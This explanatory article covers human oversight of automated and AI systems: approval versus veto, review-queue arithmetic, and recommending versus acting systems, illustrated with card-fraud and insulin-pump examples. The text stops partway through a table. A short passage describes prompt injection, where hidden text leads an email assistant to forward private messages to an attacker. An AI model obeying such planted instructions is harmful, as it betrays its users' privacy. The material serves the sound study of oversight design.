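# Human oversight of AI that decides faster than people can, and the difference between AI that recommends and AI that acts

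## What does it mean for a human or an AI to be in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means that people keep some power to approve, stop or correct what it does. Legislators, armed forces and technology companies often call this having a "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

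The expression "in the loop" comes from engineering. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty reviewed the field of artificial intelligence for NASA and sorted control systems into closed-loop systems without a human in the loop and systems with one. In a closed loop, a system measures the world, acts on it, and measures again to choose its next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating on, and reads the temperature again. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes an AI version in which sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the recordings into a result, and the result becomes a command that changes the environment. A person can take part at several points in this loop, or at none.

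### One payment in four stages

Suppose someone uses a bank customer's card to buy an expensive phone in a city the customer has never visited. The bank has to answer while the buyer waits at the till. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages, and the fraud check passes through all of them:

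1. Gathering information. The bank's software collects the amount, the shop, the location and the customer's past spending.
2. Analysing it. A model turns these into a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.
3. Choosing an action. Someone or something decides whether to let the payment through, ask the customer to confirm it, or block it.
4. Carrying it out. An instruction goes to the payment network, and the network declines the card.

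A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. One bank may have software do the gathering and scoring while an analyst chooses and carries out the response. Another may automate every stage, including declining the card. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does across these stages, and it also affects how well people cope when the machine fails.

An actuator is whatever turns an output into an effect. In a factory it may be a valve or a pump, and at the bank it is the instruction that declines the card. It may also be a trading order or a command run on a computer. A score on an analyst's screen has no actuator until the analyst acts on it.

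Every such decision also has a time budget, the time between when it falls due and when it is too late to matter. The budget is a few seconds for the card at the till, but most of a day for a transfer that leaves the account tomorrow morning, which gives an analyst time to ring the customer. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a malfunction. Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas many automated systems now decide in milliseconds.

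### Ten levels, and what happens when the person does nothing

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table applies the levels to the block on the card payment, and the last column gives the outcome if the analyst never responds.

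| Level | What the machine does | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No block |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | No block |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No block |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No block |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | No block |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The block takes effect when the time runs out |
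| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The block is already in effect |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The block is already in effect |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The block is already in effect |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | The block is already in effect |

Levels 4 to 7 matter most for oversight. At level 4, the analyst reads a suggestion to block the card, opens the account and blocks it by hand. At level 5, the software prepares the block and the analyst presses a button to approve it. The analyst decides in both cases, but the button removes the work between agreeing and acting, and may also remove some chances to reconsider. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, recommends that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than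 suggesting a preferred option, which corresponds to level 4.

The larger break comes between levels 5 and 6, where approval changes to veto. A person can prevent the block under either, but the two differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Suppose the software flags forty payments while the analyst is at lunch. Under approval, it blocks none of the forty cards and any fraud goes through, while under veto it blocks all forty, including those of honest customers abroad. The outcomes are the same if the analyst is at work but too overloaded to respond. So a designer who chooses between approval and veto also chooses which mistakes the bank will make when nobody responds.

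A veto also saves less work than it seems to. The analyst only has to press a button for the wrong blocks, but has to look at every block to find them.

The right label also depends on which action it describes. The bank could have its software hold every flagged payment until the analyst decides. The hold would then be automatic (level 7), while the final refusal would need the analyst's approval (level 5). "Human approval" would accurately describe only the refusal, though the hold alone could leave a customer stranded at a petrol station.

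Airline pilots call it management by consent when automation cannot act without their explicit agreement, and management by exception when it can start actions on its own. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when the task was less critical, or when time pressure or workload was high. High time pressure and workload are also when a person has the least time to veto an action. The survey recorded stated preferences, which may differ from what pilots do in the cockpit.

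### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene before the action takes effect. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly divided robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command, those that a human operator can override, and those that need no human input.

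Level 5 therefore puts a human in the loop, and level 6 puts a human on the loop. Where level 7 falls depends on how long the action lasts. If the action is over in an instant, the person is notified too late to stop it and is out of the loop for that action, though they can still stop the next one. If the action continues, as when cruise control holds a car's speed, the person can still cut it short after being notified.

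A recommending system is an AI whose output changes nothing until a person acts on it, while an acting system is an AI whose output takes effect without a person's approval. The line between them runs between levels 5 and 6, so a system whose actions a person can only veto is an acting system. Two banks can buy the same fraud model and use it as a recommending system in one and an acting system in the other, depending on how each bank sets it up.

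Whether a person is on the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human supervisor as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited that the supervisor was effectively out of the loop. By the same reasoning, if the bank's analyst has half a second to veto a block, no human is on the loop in practice, even though the organisation chart shows one.

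Human approval can also be a formality. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe designs in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, ticking a box in an essentially automated process. Even a person with real authority to refuse may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself and to discount evidence against it. This bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

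DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would give up the labels, at least for the Department of Defense. One of his reasons is that a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, the driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The human's place is also unclear with the unmanned aircraft the US Air Force is developing, which will take direction from the pilot of a nearby fighter. DiNapoli suggests that the pilot who "calls the play" looks like a human on the loop, but he notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, has described a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Manheim and Homewood find the same ambiguity on a factory line with a human quality inspector, which one can draw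 as a single system with a person in the loop or as an automatic line followed by a separate check.

The criticism is fair, and it makes many official assurances about humans in the loop hard to interpret. For questions about speed, a reasonable way to avoid the problem is to define the loop around a single action, such as one payment, one command or one shot. We can then ask whether a person could have stopped that action in the time available. By this definition, an analyst who set the threshold for blocking cards in January is out of the loop when the software blocks a card in June.

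Drawing the loop that way leaves out the analyst's work in January, and DiNapoli also objects that talk of loops ignores earlier human involvement. Manheim and Homewood offer terms that include this earlier work. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for policy and governance. Their example of control without a person present is an engine's fuel injector pump. It works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers define its permitted behaviour in advance and build the limits into the machine.

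### Two meanings of "AI-in-the-loop"

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop. In their example of a video service that takes corrections from people but decides what to show, the AI is in charge and the human is in its loop. In another example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and an AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may agree or may answer that relieving the acute pain matters more, so the human is in charge and the AI is in the human's loop. The difference affects how the systems should be tested. Accuracy is an informative measure for the video service, but testing the physician's tool requires measuring whether patients do better. Other researchers have called the same assisting role "algorithm-in-the-loop",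 which *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) contrasts with handing a large volume of decisions to the AI.

Natarajan and colleagues classify fraud detection as a task to automate, with AI flagging transactions and humans confirming. If the bank cannot block a card until a person confirms, then by the definition above a human is in the loop and the AI is a system that recommends. Their classification depends on which party drives the process, whereas the definition above depends on what the system can do without a person's approval, so the same arrangement can be classified differently under each.

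"AI-in-the-loop" also has a nearly opposite meaning, in which an AI performs a decision or review step that a person would otherwise perform. Suppose the bank's analysts cannot keep up, so the bank gives the flagged payments to a language model that reads each customer's history and blocks or releases the card. Every flagged payment still goes through a review step, but no person approves the block any more, so the bank now runs an acting system. From here on, AI-in-the-loop has this meaning.

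### Does more automation mean less human control?

The ten levels run along a single line, with the person in charge at one end and the machine at the other. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this makes every step towards automation look like a step away from human control, when designers can often have both. He replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for control. Playing the piano involves a lot of human control and little automation. An airbag is the opposite. Mousetraps and land mines have little of either. For most difficult tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

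Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. He treats the 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation, because Boeing left its automatic flight-control software out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected.

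The four stages are already more flexible than a single scale of automation, since a machine can do all of the gathering and none of the choosing. Shneiderman thinks they do not go far enough, because full automation still looks like the goal. He seems to be right about whole systems. The bank could add software that explains each fraud score in a sentence and lets the analyst reverse any block with one click, which would increase both automation and human control.

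His argument is weaker for a single action at the moment it takes effect. The block either waits for the analyst or takes effect without them, and a better screen does not change that. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, where he writes that there is no time for human intervention. For those, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring during use.

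## Why does faster decision-making push people out of the loop?

Speed can take a decision away from people in two ways. In a deadline problem, a single decision must be made before anyone could react. In a volume problem, a person would have time to review any one decision, but decisions arrive faster than the available people can review them. People often call both problems "machine speed", but they have different remedies. Adding a second analyst can halve the first one's workload, but it doesn't help when a decision is due in a twentieth of a second.

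### How long do people have?

Electrical protection has some of the shortest deadlines. When a fallen tree short-circuits a high-voltage line, automatic relays typically have about a tenth of a second to disconnect it before the disturbance spreads. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. In automated trading, firms compete over thousandths of a second or less. Adding staff would not make human approval fast enough in either case.

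A bank has a few seconds to decide on a card payment. According to *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026), a model needs less than a tenth of a second to score a case, while a human review takes minutes. The bank can therefore get a fraud score while the buyer is still at the till, but it has to hold the payment to get a human judgement.

The time defenders have to stop a network intrusion varies widely. Security companies measure "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to spread to other machines on a network after first gaining access. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. An analyst who sees the alert immediately could often stop an average intruder, but not the fastest.

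People have more time to repair a newly disclosed software flaw, though less than they used to. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack on it fell below a day in 2026, according to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. That leaves hours for someone to check a repair before installing it.

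### The arithmetic of a review queue

Volume can also be a problem. One analyst at the bank reviews flagged payments and needs two minutes for each on average, so the analyst can clear 30 an hour. If 24 arrive every hour, the analyst has 12 minutes to spare on average. A queue still forms whenever several payments arrive together or one takes much longer to review, because the analyst cannot save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next rush.

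Suppose payments arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Queueing theory then gives the average time, in hours, from a payment's arrival to the analyst's decision as 1 / (30 − arrivals per hour).

| Payments arriving per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
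| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 40 | More than 100% | No stable average: the backlog grows by 10 an hour |

When arrivals rise from 24 to 29 an hour, the work grows by about a fifth, but the delay grows sixfold. At 40 an hour, about 80 payments are still waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and the analyst would need another two hours and 40 minutes to clear them even if no more came in.

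Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which separates the causes of the delay. The average wait before a review begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). In the table c² is 1, and adding the two minutes of the review itself gives the figures shown. If every review took exactly two minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. At 29 arrivals the total would drop from 60 minutes to 31. More uniform reviews therefore help, but the first factor still grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

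The same formula shows how an AI assistant can save work and still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that people do by hand with tasks that an AI drafts and a person checks. The manual tasks take an hour each, with little variation. The checked tasks take 51 minutes on average, but a few contain errors that the checker misses and that take a long time to repair later. With one task arriving every two hours, their figures imply an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with the AI. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the effect, not to estimate how often it occurs in real offices.

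They also show why a busy reviewer might sensibly check less, without assuming that the reviewer is lazy or trusts the machine too much. Time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. In their model, the reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent chance of error exceeds θ / (κK), where θ is the loss from the delay, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common raises this threshold from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore stops checking drafts with a 20% chance of error, even though there are now more of them.

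Wang and Rachev, at Texas Tech University, study the earlier choice of whether to send a case to a person at all. In their draft of February 2026, an algorithm gives each task a risk score, and the system either lets the algorithm decide or adds the task to a queue for human reviewers. The system should choose human review when the expected cost of an algorithmic error is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay to other cases. They prove that the threshold for human review should rise as the queue gets longer, because the cost of delay grows with the backlog. The threshold should fall when the algorithm becomes less reliable, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods, as long as the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion.

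Their most useful result for oversight is a limit on what such sorting can achieve. An organisation's safety standard implies a minimum number of cases that people have to review. If that minimum is higher, on average, than the number reviewers can clear, either the queue grows forever or the organisation breaks its standard. Better sorting cannot fix this, so the organisation has to hire more reviewers or take on fewer cases.

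Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation team of five reviewers, who receive ten items a minute between them and can each clear 1.2. (They give the team's capacity as 7.5 a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6.) With a fixed threshold for human review, the rate of severe errors was 41%. It fell to 4.7% when the threshold adjusted to the queue, and to 2.5% when it also adjusted to the algorithm's reliability. The fixed threshold was a weak comparison because it left the reviewers almost idle. Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, so their model probably overstates what a busy team can do.

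### What overloaded people do

Reviewers in a mathematical model follow the best rule for their queue. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, describe what they expect real officers to do. The title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women cannot wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so they hide the surplus in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

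Hill and Gerras think that military staff who have to approve an AI's recommendations in a fast war will face the same pressure. They could ask for help, but their colleagues will be swamped too, and giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvising, and Hill and Gerras give three examples:

- **Bundling decisions.** An officer approves a package of recommendations at once, with little knowledge of the individual items. The organisation may still say that it has a human in the loop, but Hill and Gerras regard the officer as being on the loop in practice.
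- **Deferring to the machine.** The officer accepts recommendations without the checks that the procedure requires, as one Israeli intelligence officer described doing with AI-generated bombing targets.
- **Changing the settings.** The officer gives some decisions a lower priority, extends the time allowed for a response, cuts down the information on the screen, or lets the AI handle more cases alone. This relieves one desk, but can disrupt other units that rely on the same timing.

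The essay argues by analogy and draws on a few remarks from people who used one targeting system, so we can't learn from it how common these behaviours are. The queue models support part of the argument, since they also predict less checking under load. They also complicate the verdict on changing the settings, because Wang and Rachev recommend sending fewer cases to people as the backlog grows. The important difference seems to be who changes the setting and within what limits. A bank can decide in advance how far its threshold may move and record every change, whereas if an exhausted officer moves a threshold without permission, everyone else still believes the old rule applies.

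Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable". Their argument requires both that people are overloaded and that an enemy controls the pace of decisions, since an organisation that controlled the pace itself could slow down instead.

### The competitive argument and cyber defence

The Cipher Brief article sets out this premise using the military's "OODA loop", in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but if a person has to decide, the cycle still moves at that person's pace. A rival who removes the human step can complete many cycles in the same time. An attacking program could fail to get into a network one way and try several others before the defender's analyst finished reading the first alert.

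The article limits this argument to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It accepts that people should make most decisions, including those in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. Cyber defence is its main case because the pressure is already strong there and mistakes put fewer lives directly at risk than mistakes with weapons.

Good evidence shows that attackers have become faster. The Zero Day Clock's average fell from about a year in 2021 to a month in 2025, then to less than a day in 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminals often break into a network and then pass the access to a second group, which may install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the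 first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

In response to such pressure, Microsoft stopped requiring human approval for every remedy by default in Defender for Endpoint, software that investigates alerts and proposes remedies, such as removing a malicious file. It first changed the default for new customers. In *Automation defaults are changing* (2021), a company blog post signed israelcohen, it announced that it would also switch customers who had opted into previews to automatic remedies. Microsoft said it had seen thousands of cases in which organisations with full automation contained a threat, while others remained at high risk because remedies were waiting for approval. Customers with full automation also had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed.

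Those figures come from the seller, and customers could choose their settings, so the ones with full automation may have had better security in other respects. The mechanism is still believable. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a remedy that nobody approves lapses after seven days and counts as rejected. An understaffed team would therefore leave the malware in place. Before it changed the default, Microsoft also reduced the harm from mistakes by improving the software's accuracy and letting customers undo its actions.

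Other figures from Mandiant weaken the case for removing people from cyber defence in general. Intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them in 2025, up from 11, and for espionage the median was 122 days. When an intrusion goes unnoticed for two weeks, removing a two-minute approval makes almost no difference. Kutscher also says that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures.

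Attackers' tools have improved since then. The Cipher Brief article cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. On balance, the competitive argument is strong for actions such as cutting an infected laptop off the network, where minutes matter and the defender can reverse a mistake. It is much weaker for letting software decide how to rebuild a company's systems afterwards.

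### Slower decisions and more reviewers

Many decisions gain little from machine speed, even when a rival is involved. If a spy has been inside a network for 122 days, spending one more hour planning their removal adds almost nothing to the damage. Speed can also do harm. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a podcast episode that draws on many wargames, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the Army War College warn about machines rushing people into decisions that may be tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

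Sometimes delay is a safeguard because it gives a person time to question the machine. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack, but a system that responded in milliseconds would have left no time for doubt. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, gives an invented example of an agent that buys supplies. The agent may place small orders by itself, but the software holds any order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes while a manager decides. If nobody answers, the software refuses the order. A purchase like this can probably wait ten minutes.

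*SARC* also proposes testing whether human review is fast enough by comparing the average wait for a reviewer with the time during which someone could still undo the action without the cost rising. If the wait is longer, the designer can add reviewers, send cases to them earlier, or block that kind of action. When no reviewer is free in time, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. This works well for purchases, since a refused order rarely does much harm, but badly for the infected laptop, since refusing to disconnect it lets the intruder carry on.

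Adding reviewers helps more than one might expect. With 40 flagged payments an hour, one analyst falls further behind all day, but two equally fast analysts sharing a queue would settle each payment in an average of 3.6 minutes, including the wait. Sorting by risk can also let a single analyst keep up. If the bank lets the 16 least suspicious of the 40 payments through, the analyst settles the other 24 in an average of ten minutes each, including the wait, but the bank misses any fraud among the 16. Microsoft's software has an intermediate setting of this kind, which requires approval for changes to operating-system folders and handles files elsewhere automatically.

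Staffing human review becomes unrealistic at the largest volumes. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim writes that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, though he gives no source for the figure. Reviewing a million transactions an hour, at two minutes each, would take more than 33,000 people working at once. If software flagged one transaction in a thousand, 34 reviewers could just keep up. They would review only the flagged transactions, and the software would act on the other 999,000 without them.

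The remaining option is to slow the machine to the pace of its reviewers. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, goes further, arguing that as AI becomes more capable, people will need to use it less in fields where errors have severe consequences. A hospital or a court may be able to accept such limits, but for a network under attack they would mean giving up the race that The Cipher Brief article describes.

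### From approval to AI review

Organisations often hand decisions to machines in stages. At first, people approve each action. Then they can only veto actions, then they monitor only the system as a whole, and finally another AI does the reviewing. If more reviewers would have made a step unnecessary, the organisation took it because of the volume of decisions rather than a lack of time, and chose to save money, perhaps for good reasons.

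People have to move from approving actions to vetoing them when serious harm would occur before they could approve anything. If an intruder spreads in 27 seconds, a defender has little choice. If the intruder takes 29 minutes, a well-staffed team could still approve each remedy, so keeping approval would mainly mean paying for the team. In 2021, Microsoft cited both the damage done while remedies waited and the staff time that automation would free.

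A veto still requires someone to look at every action, so many organisations move on to monitoring, in which staff watch alarms, samples and totals, such as the number of cards blocked in the past hour. Relays and high-speed trades have to be overseen this way because each action is over before anyone could veto it. A bank can hold some transfers until the afternoon, which leaves time for a veto, but monitoring them instead lets it employ fewer analysts.

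Kazim, who co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues for the last step. He proposes that one AI should watch another, independently and within limits set by people. The system would log its actions and make them reversible. People would still be responsible for the consequences, but their work would move from reviewing outputs to designing the system. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, counts authority over a system's design as meaningful human involvement, along with the power to override a decision, so it would accept some arrangements of this kind. The designers would still be out of the loop for each action the system takes.

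Kazim's argument is strongest on volume, because no one can read a record of every step that thousands of software agents take. Deadlines alone rarely force anyone to choose AI review over human review. *SARC* estimates that one call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds, while a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, can run in microseconds to a few milliseconds. A language model is therefore too slow to review a trade or a relay, so fixed rules or small, fast classifiers have to do it. If a human review takes two minutes, a language model's speed matters only when the decision is due between tens of seconds and two minutes. When the deadline is longer, people have time to do the review, so a bank that replaces its analysts with a language model is choosing to pay fewer analysts.

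## What changes when an AI acts instead of advising?

A bank's fraud model will sometimes give an honest payment a high fraud score, whether or not analysts review its scores. Suppose a customer told the bank this morning that they would be abroad, and a clerk noted this in a file the model does not use. If the score only appears on an analyst's screen, the analyst may find the note and release the payment. If the score triggers the block directly, the network declines the card at the till and again at the hotel.

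A mistaken recommendation takes effect only if a person, who may have other information, accepts it. If the AI controls an actuator, the same mistake takes effect at once, may repeat before anyone notices, and can alter the next measurement the system uses.

### A faulty glucose sensor

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose (sugar) in their blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can lower it so far that the person loses consciousness or dies. Many patients wear a sensor that estimates their glucose every few minutes. In the following invented example, software uses the sensor's reading to calculate a dose.

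Someone's glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), exactly on target, but their sensor wrongly shows 170. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the software calculates a dose of (170 − 110) / 50 = 1.2 units, when the right dose is zero.

If the software only advises, it shows "1.2 units" on a phone. The person may feel fine, doubt the reading and prick a finger to check it. If they take the dose anyway, their glucose will eventually fall by 60 mg/dL to 50, which is dangerous. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) classes anything at or below 55 mg/dL as significant hypoglycaemia, or very low glucose. Still, the person has taken only one needless dose, and eating sugar can counter it.

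The same calculation could instead drive a pump. A naive controller would repeat it every five minutes without accounting for the doses it had already given. If the sensor were stuck at 170, the controller would give six doses of 1.2 units in half an hour, or 7.2 units in total. By the same rule, that much insulin would lower glucose by 360 mg/dL, more than three times the person's actual level. Without prompt treatment, the overdose could kill them.

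Doctors in Japan dealt with a similar error in a real patient. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy with an automated insulin pump who received the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) through a drip after an operation. The drug interferes with the chemistry of some glucose sensors. An hour after the first dose, the boy's sensor showed 171 mg/dL while a blood test showed 95. Over six doses, the doctors estimated that the error peaked at between 55 and 114 mg/dL. They had switched the pump to manual mode, so the false readings could not trigger extra insulin, and the boy's glucose did not fall too low. They could do this because they knew about the painkiller, information the pump did not have.

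### Delay

Because advice waits for a person, there is time for a finger-prick test, but good advice also does nothing while the person is asleep.

Automatic insulin delivery seems to help most at night. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) analysed data from about 9,000 people who used Control-IQ, an algorithm that adjusts an insulin pump, for a year. Users' median time in the recommended glucose range rose from 64% to 74%. Among those with type 1 diabetes, most of the gain came at night, and the median passed 90% between 4 and 7 a.m. Time below the range stayed at about 1%, although time at very low glucose levels rose by less than a minute a day.

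Nearly all of these people had previously used software that could pause insulin but not add it, so they already had some automation. The analysis had no control group, and both researchers work at the University of Virginia, which developed the algorithm. But they also cite a six-month randomised trial of 168 people, in which Control-IQ increased time in range by 11 percentage points compared with a pump and sensor without it. On this evidence, requiring a person to approve every adjustment would make many users worse off.

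### Repetition

In the invented example, the adviser makes one wrong suggestion while the naive controller gives six wrong doses. In an article on AI that takes actions, the IET, a British engineering institution, makes the same point about office software, saying that one wrong decision is noise but becomes an incident when applied to 5,000 support tickets. An accuracy figure can hide this, because a system that is right 97% of the time might make 150 scattered mistakes in 5,000 tickets or apply one wrong rule to every ticket of a certain kind. The damage from the wrong rule depends on how many tickets the system changes before someone notices.

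When an AI repeats wrong advice, a person has several chances to catch the error. If each check were independent, someone who catches one wrong suggestion in ten would have a 47% chance of catching at least one out of six. In practice the checks are rarely independent, because a person who trusts a faulty sensor will probably still trust it five minutes later.

Real insulin systems prevent the runaway dosing in the example mainly by tracking the insulin they have already given. After the first 1.2 units, the system would again calculate a need for 1.2 units, subtract the 1.2 units still active in the body, and give nothing. It would give more only as the earlier dose wore off. The stuck sensor would still keep about 1.2 unneeded units active, which is harmful, but the excess would not grow every five minutes.

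Control-IQ further restricts automatic correction doses. It gives at most one an hour, only when it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, and delivers only 60% of the amount it calculates. A steady false reading of 170 would therefore increase the background flow of insulin but not trigger a correction.

Manufacturers also cap total delivery. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Alerts on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*, the pump suspends insulin once it reaches a two-hour maximum, such as half of the person's total daily insulin. For someone who uses 40 units a day, that cap would be 20 units, so it alone would not have stopped the naive controller from giving 7.2 units in half an hour.

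### Feedback

In a closed loop, each action changes the next measurement, which usually makes the system more accurate. Suppose a person's glucose is 170 mg/dL, but today a unit of insulin lowers it by only 40 instead of 50. If they follow one suggestion of 1.2 units, they end up at 122, above the target of 110. A controller would measure the remaining 12 mg/dL and add a little more insulin.

This feedback can correct a wrong dose but not a wrong measurement. Suppose the sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too high. The controller adds insulin until the reading falls to 110, at which point the person's true glucose is 50. The screen then shows a perfect result, and a better controller would only hold the person at that dangerous level more precisely. Someone who followed every suggestion based on the same sensor would reach the same level. To discover the error, either person needs evidence from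 outside the loop, such as a finger-prick test or feeling shaky.

A fraud model that acts can also degrade the data used to retrain it. If an analyst releases a suspicious payment, the bank later learns whether the customer disputes it, but if the model blocks the payment, the bank may never learn that it was legitimate. Retraining the model only on payments that went through is then unlikely to correct the mistake.

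*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a human in the loop. It argues that a system that cannot adjust to its own results needs a person to improve it, which gives that person a chance to apply their judgement. The essay concedes that someone could build a closed loop by joining two open-loop systems. One commenter replied that manufacturers have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controller can change a setting. This is a good reason not to restrict feedback in general. The proposal makes more sense for AI that retrains itself, since retraining could change how it responds to everything, whereas a pump's feedback only changes the next dose.

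### Reversibility

A wrong suggestion is easy to discard before anyone acts on it, but undoing an action takes a second action, which may be difficult or impossible. If an insulin pump gives too much insulin, it can stop giving more but can't remove what it has already given, so the person has to eat something to raise their glucose. A bank can unblock a wrongly blocked card in seconds, but by then the customer may have missed a train.

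Mistakes by some AI systems that act are easier to correct than mistakes by ones that only advise. A program that sorts email into folders acts without approval, but its user can move a message back, while a surgeon who follows wrong advice may do permanent harm. Mistakes are also easier to correct when each action is small. A pump that gives a tiny dose every five minutes can make up for a slightly excessive one by withholding the next few. A person who injects a large dose on an AI's advice can't take any of it back.

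### Exposure to attack

An attacker who tampers with the data used by an AI that only advises can change its recommendations, but still has to fool the person reading them. If the AI's output goes straight to an actuator, the attacker may be able to control the machine by controlling the data.

Language models add a further risk because the material they read can contain instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping a model will follow them. An assistant that can only summarise email might produce a misleading summary. If it can also send email, the same hidden text might make it forward private messages to the attacker.

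AI that only makes recommendations can also give attackers a way in. Suppose a factory buys software that recommends maintenance, but the supplier connects it to the control network with an account that can change settings. Someone who takes over that account can send commands to the machinery. For security purposes, the software counts as an adviser only if its connection cannot carry commands.

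### How an approved insulin system divides the work

Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump both advises and acts. It has a calculator that suggests doses and an algorithm that controls the pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the latest version of the algorithm in December 2025. In the clearance document, Insulet describes the calculator and the algorithm as functionally independent (FDA, 2025).

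The algorithm runs on the pump, which the person wears on their body, so it can keep adjusting insulin even when their phone is out of reach (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2021, *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*). The calculator runs in an app and delivers nothing until the person confirms the dose. The table, based on Insulet's guide, shows who does what.

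| Situation | What the device does | What the person does |
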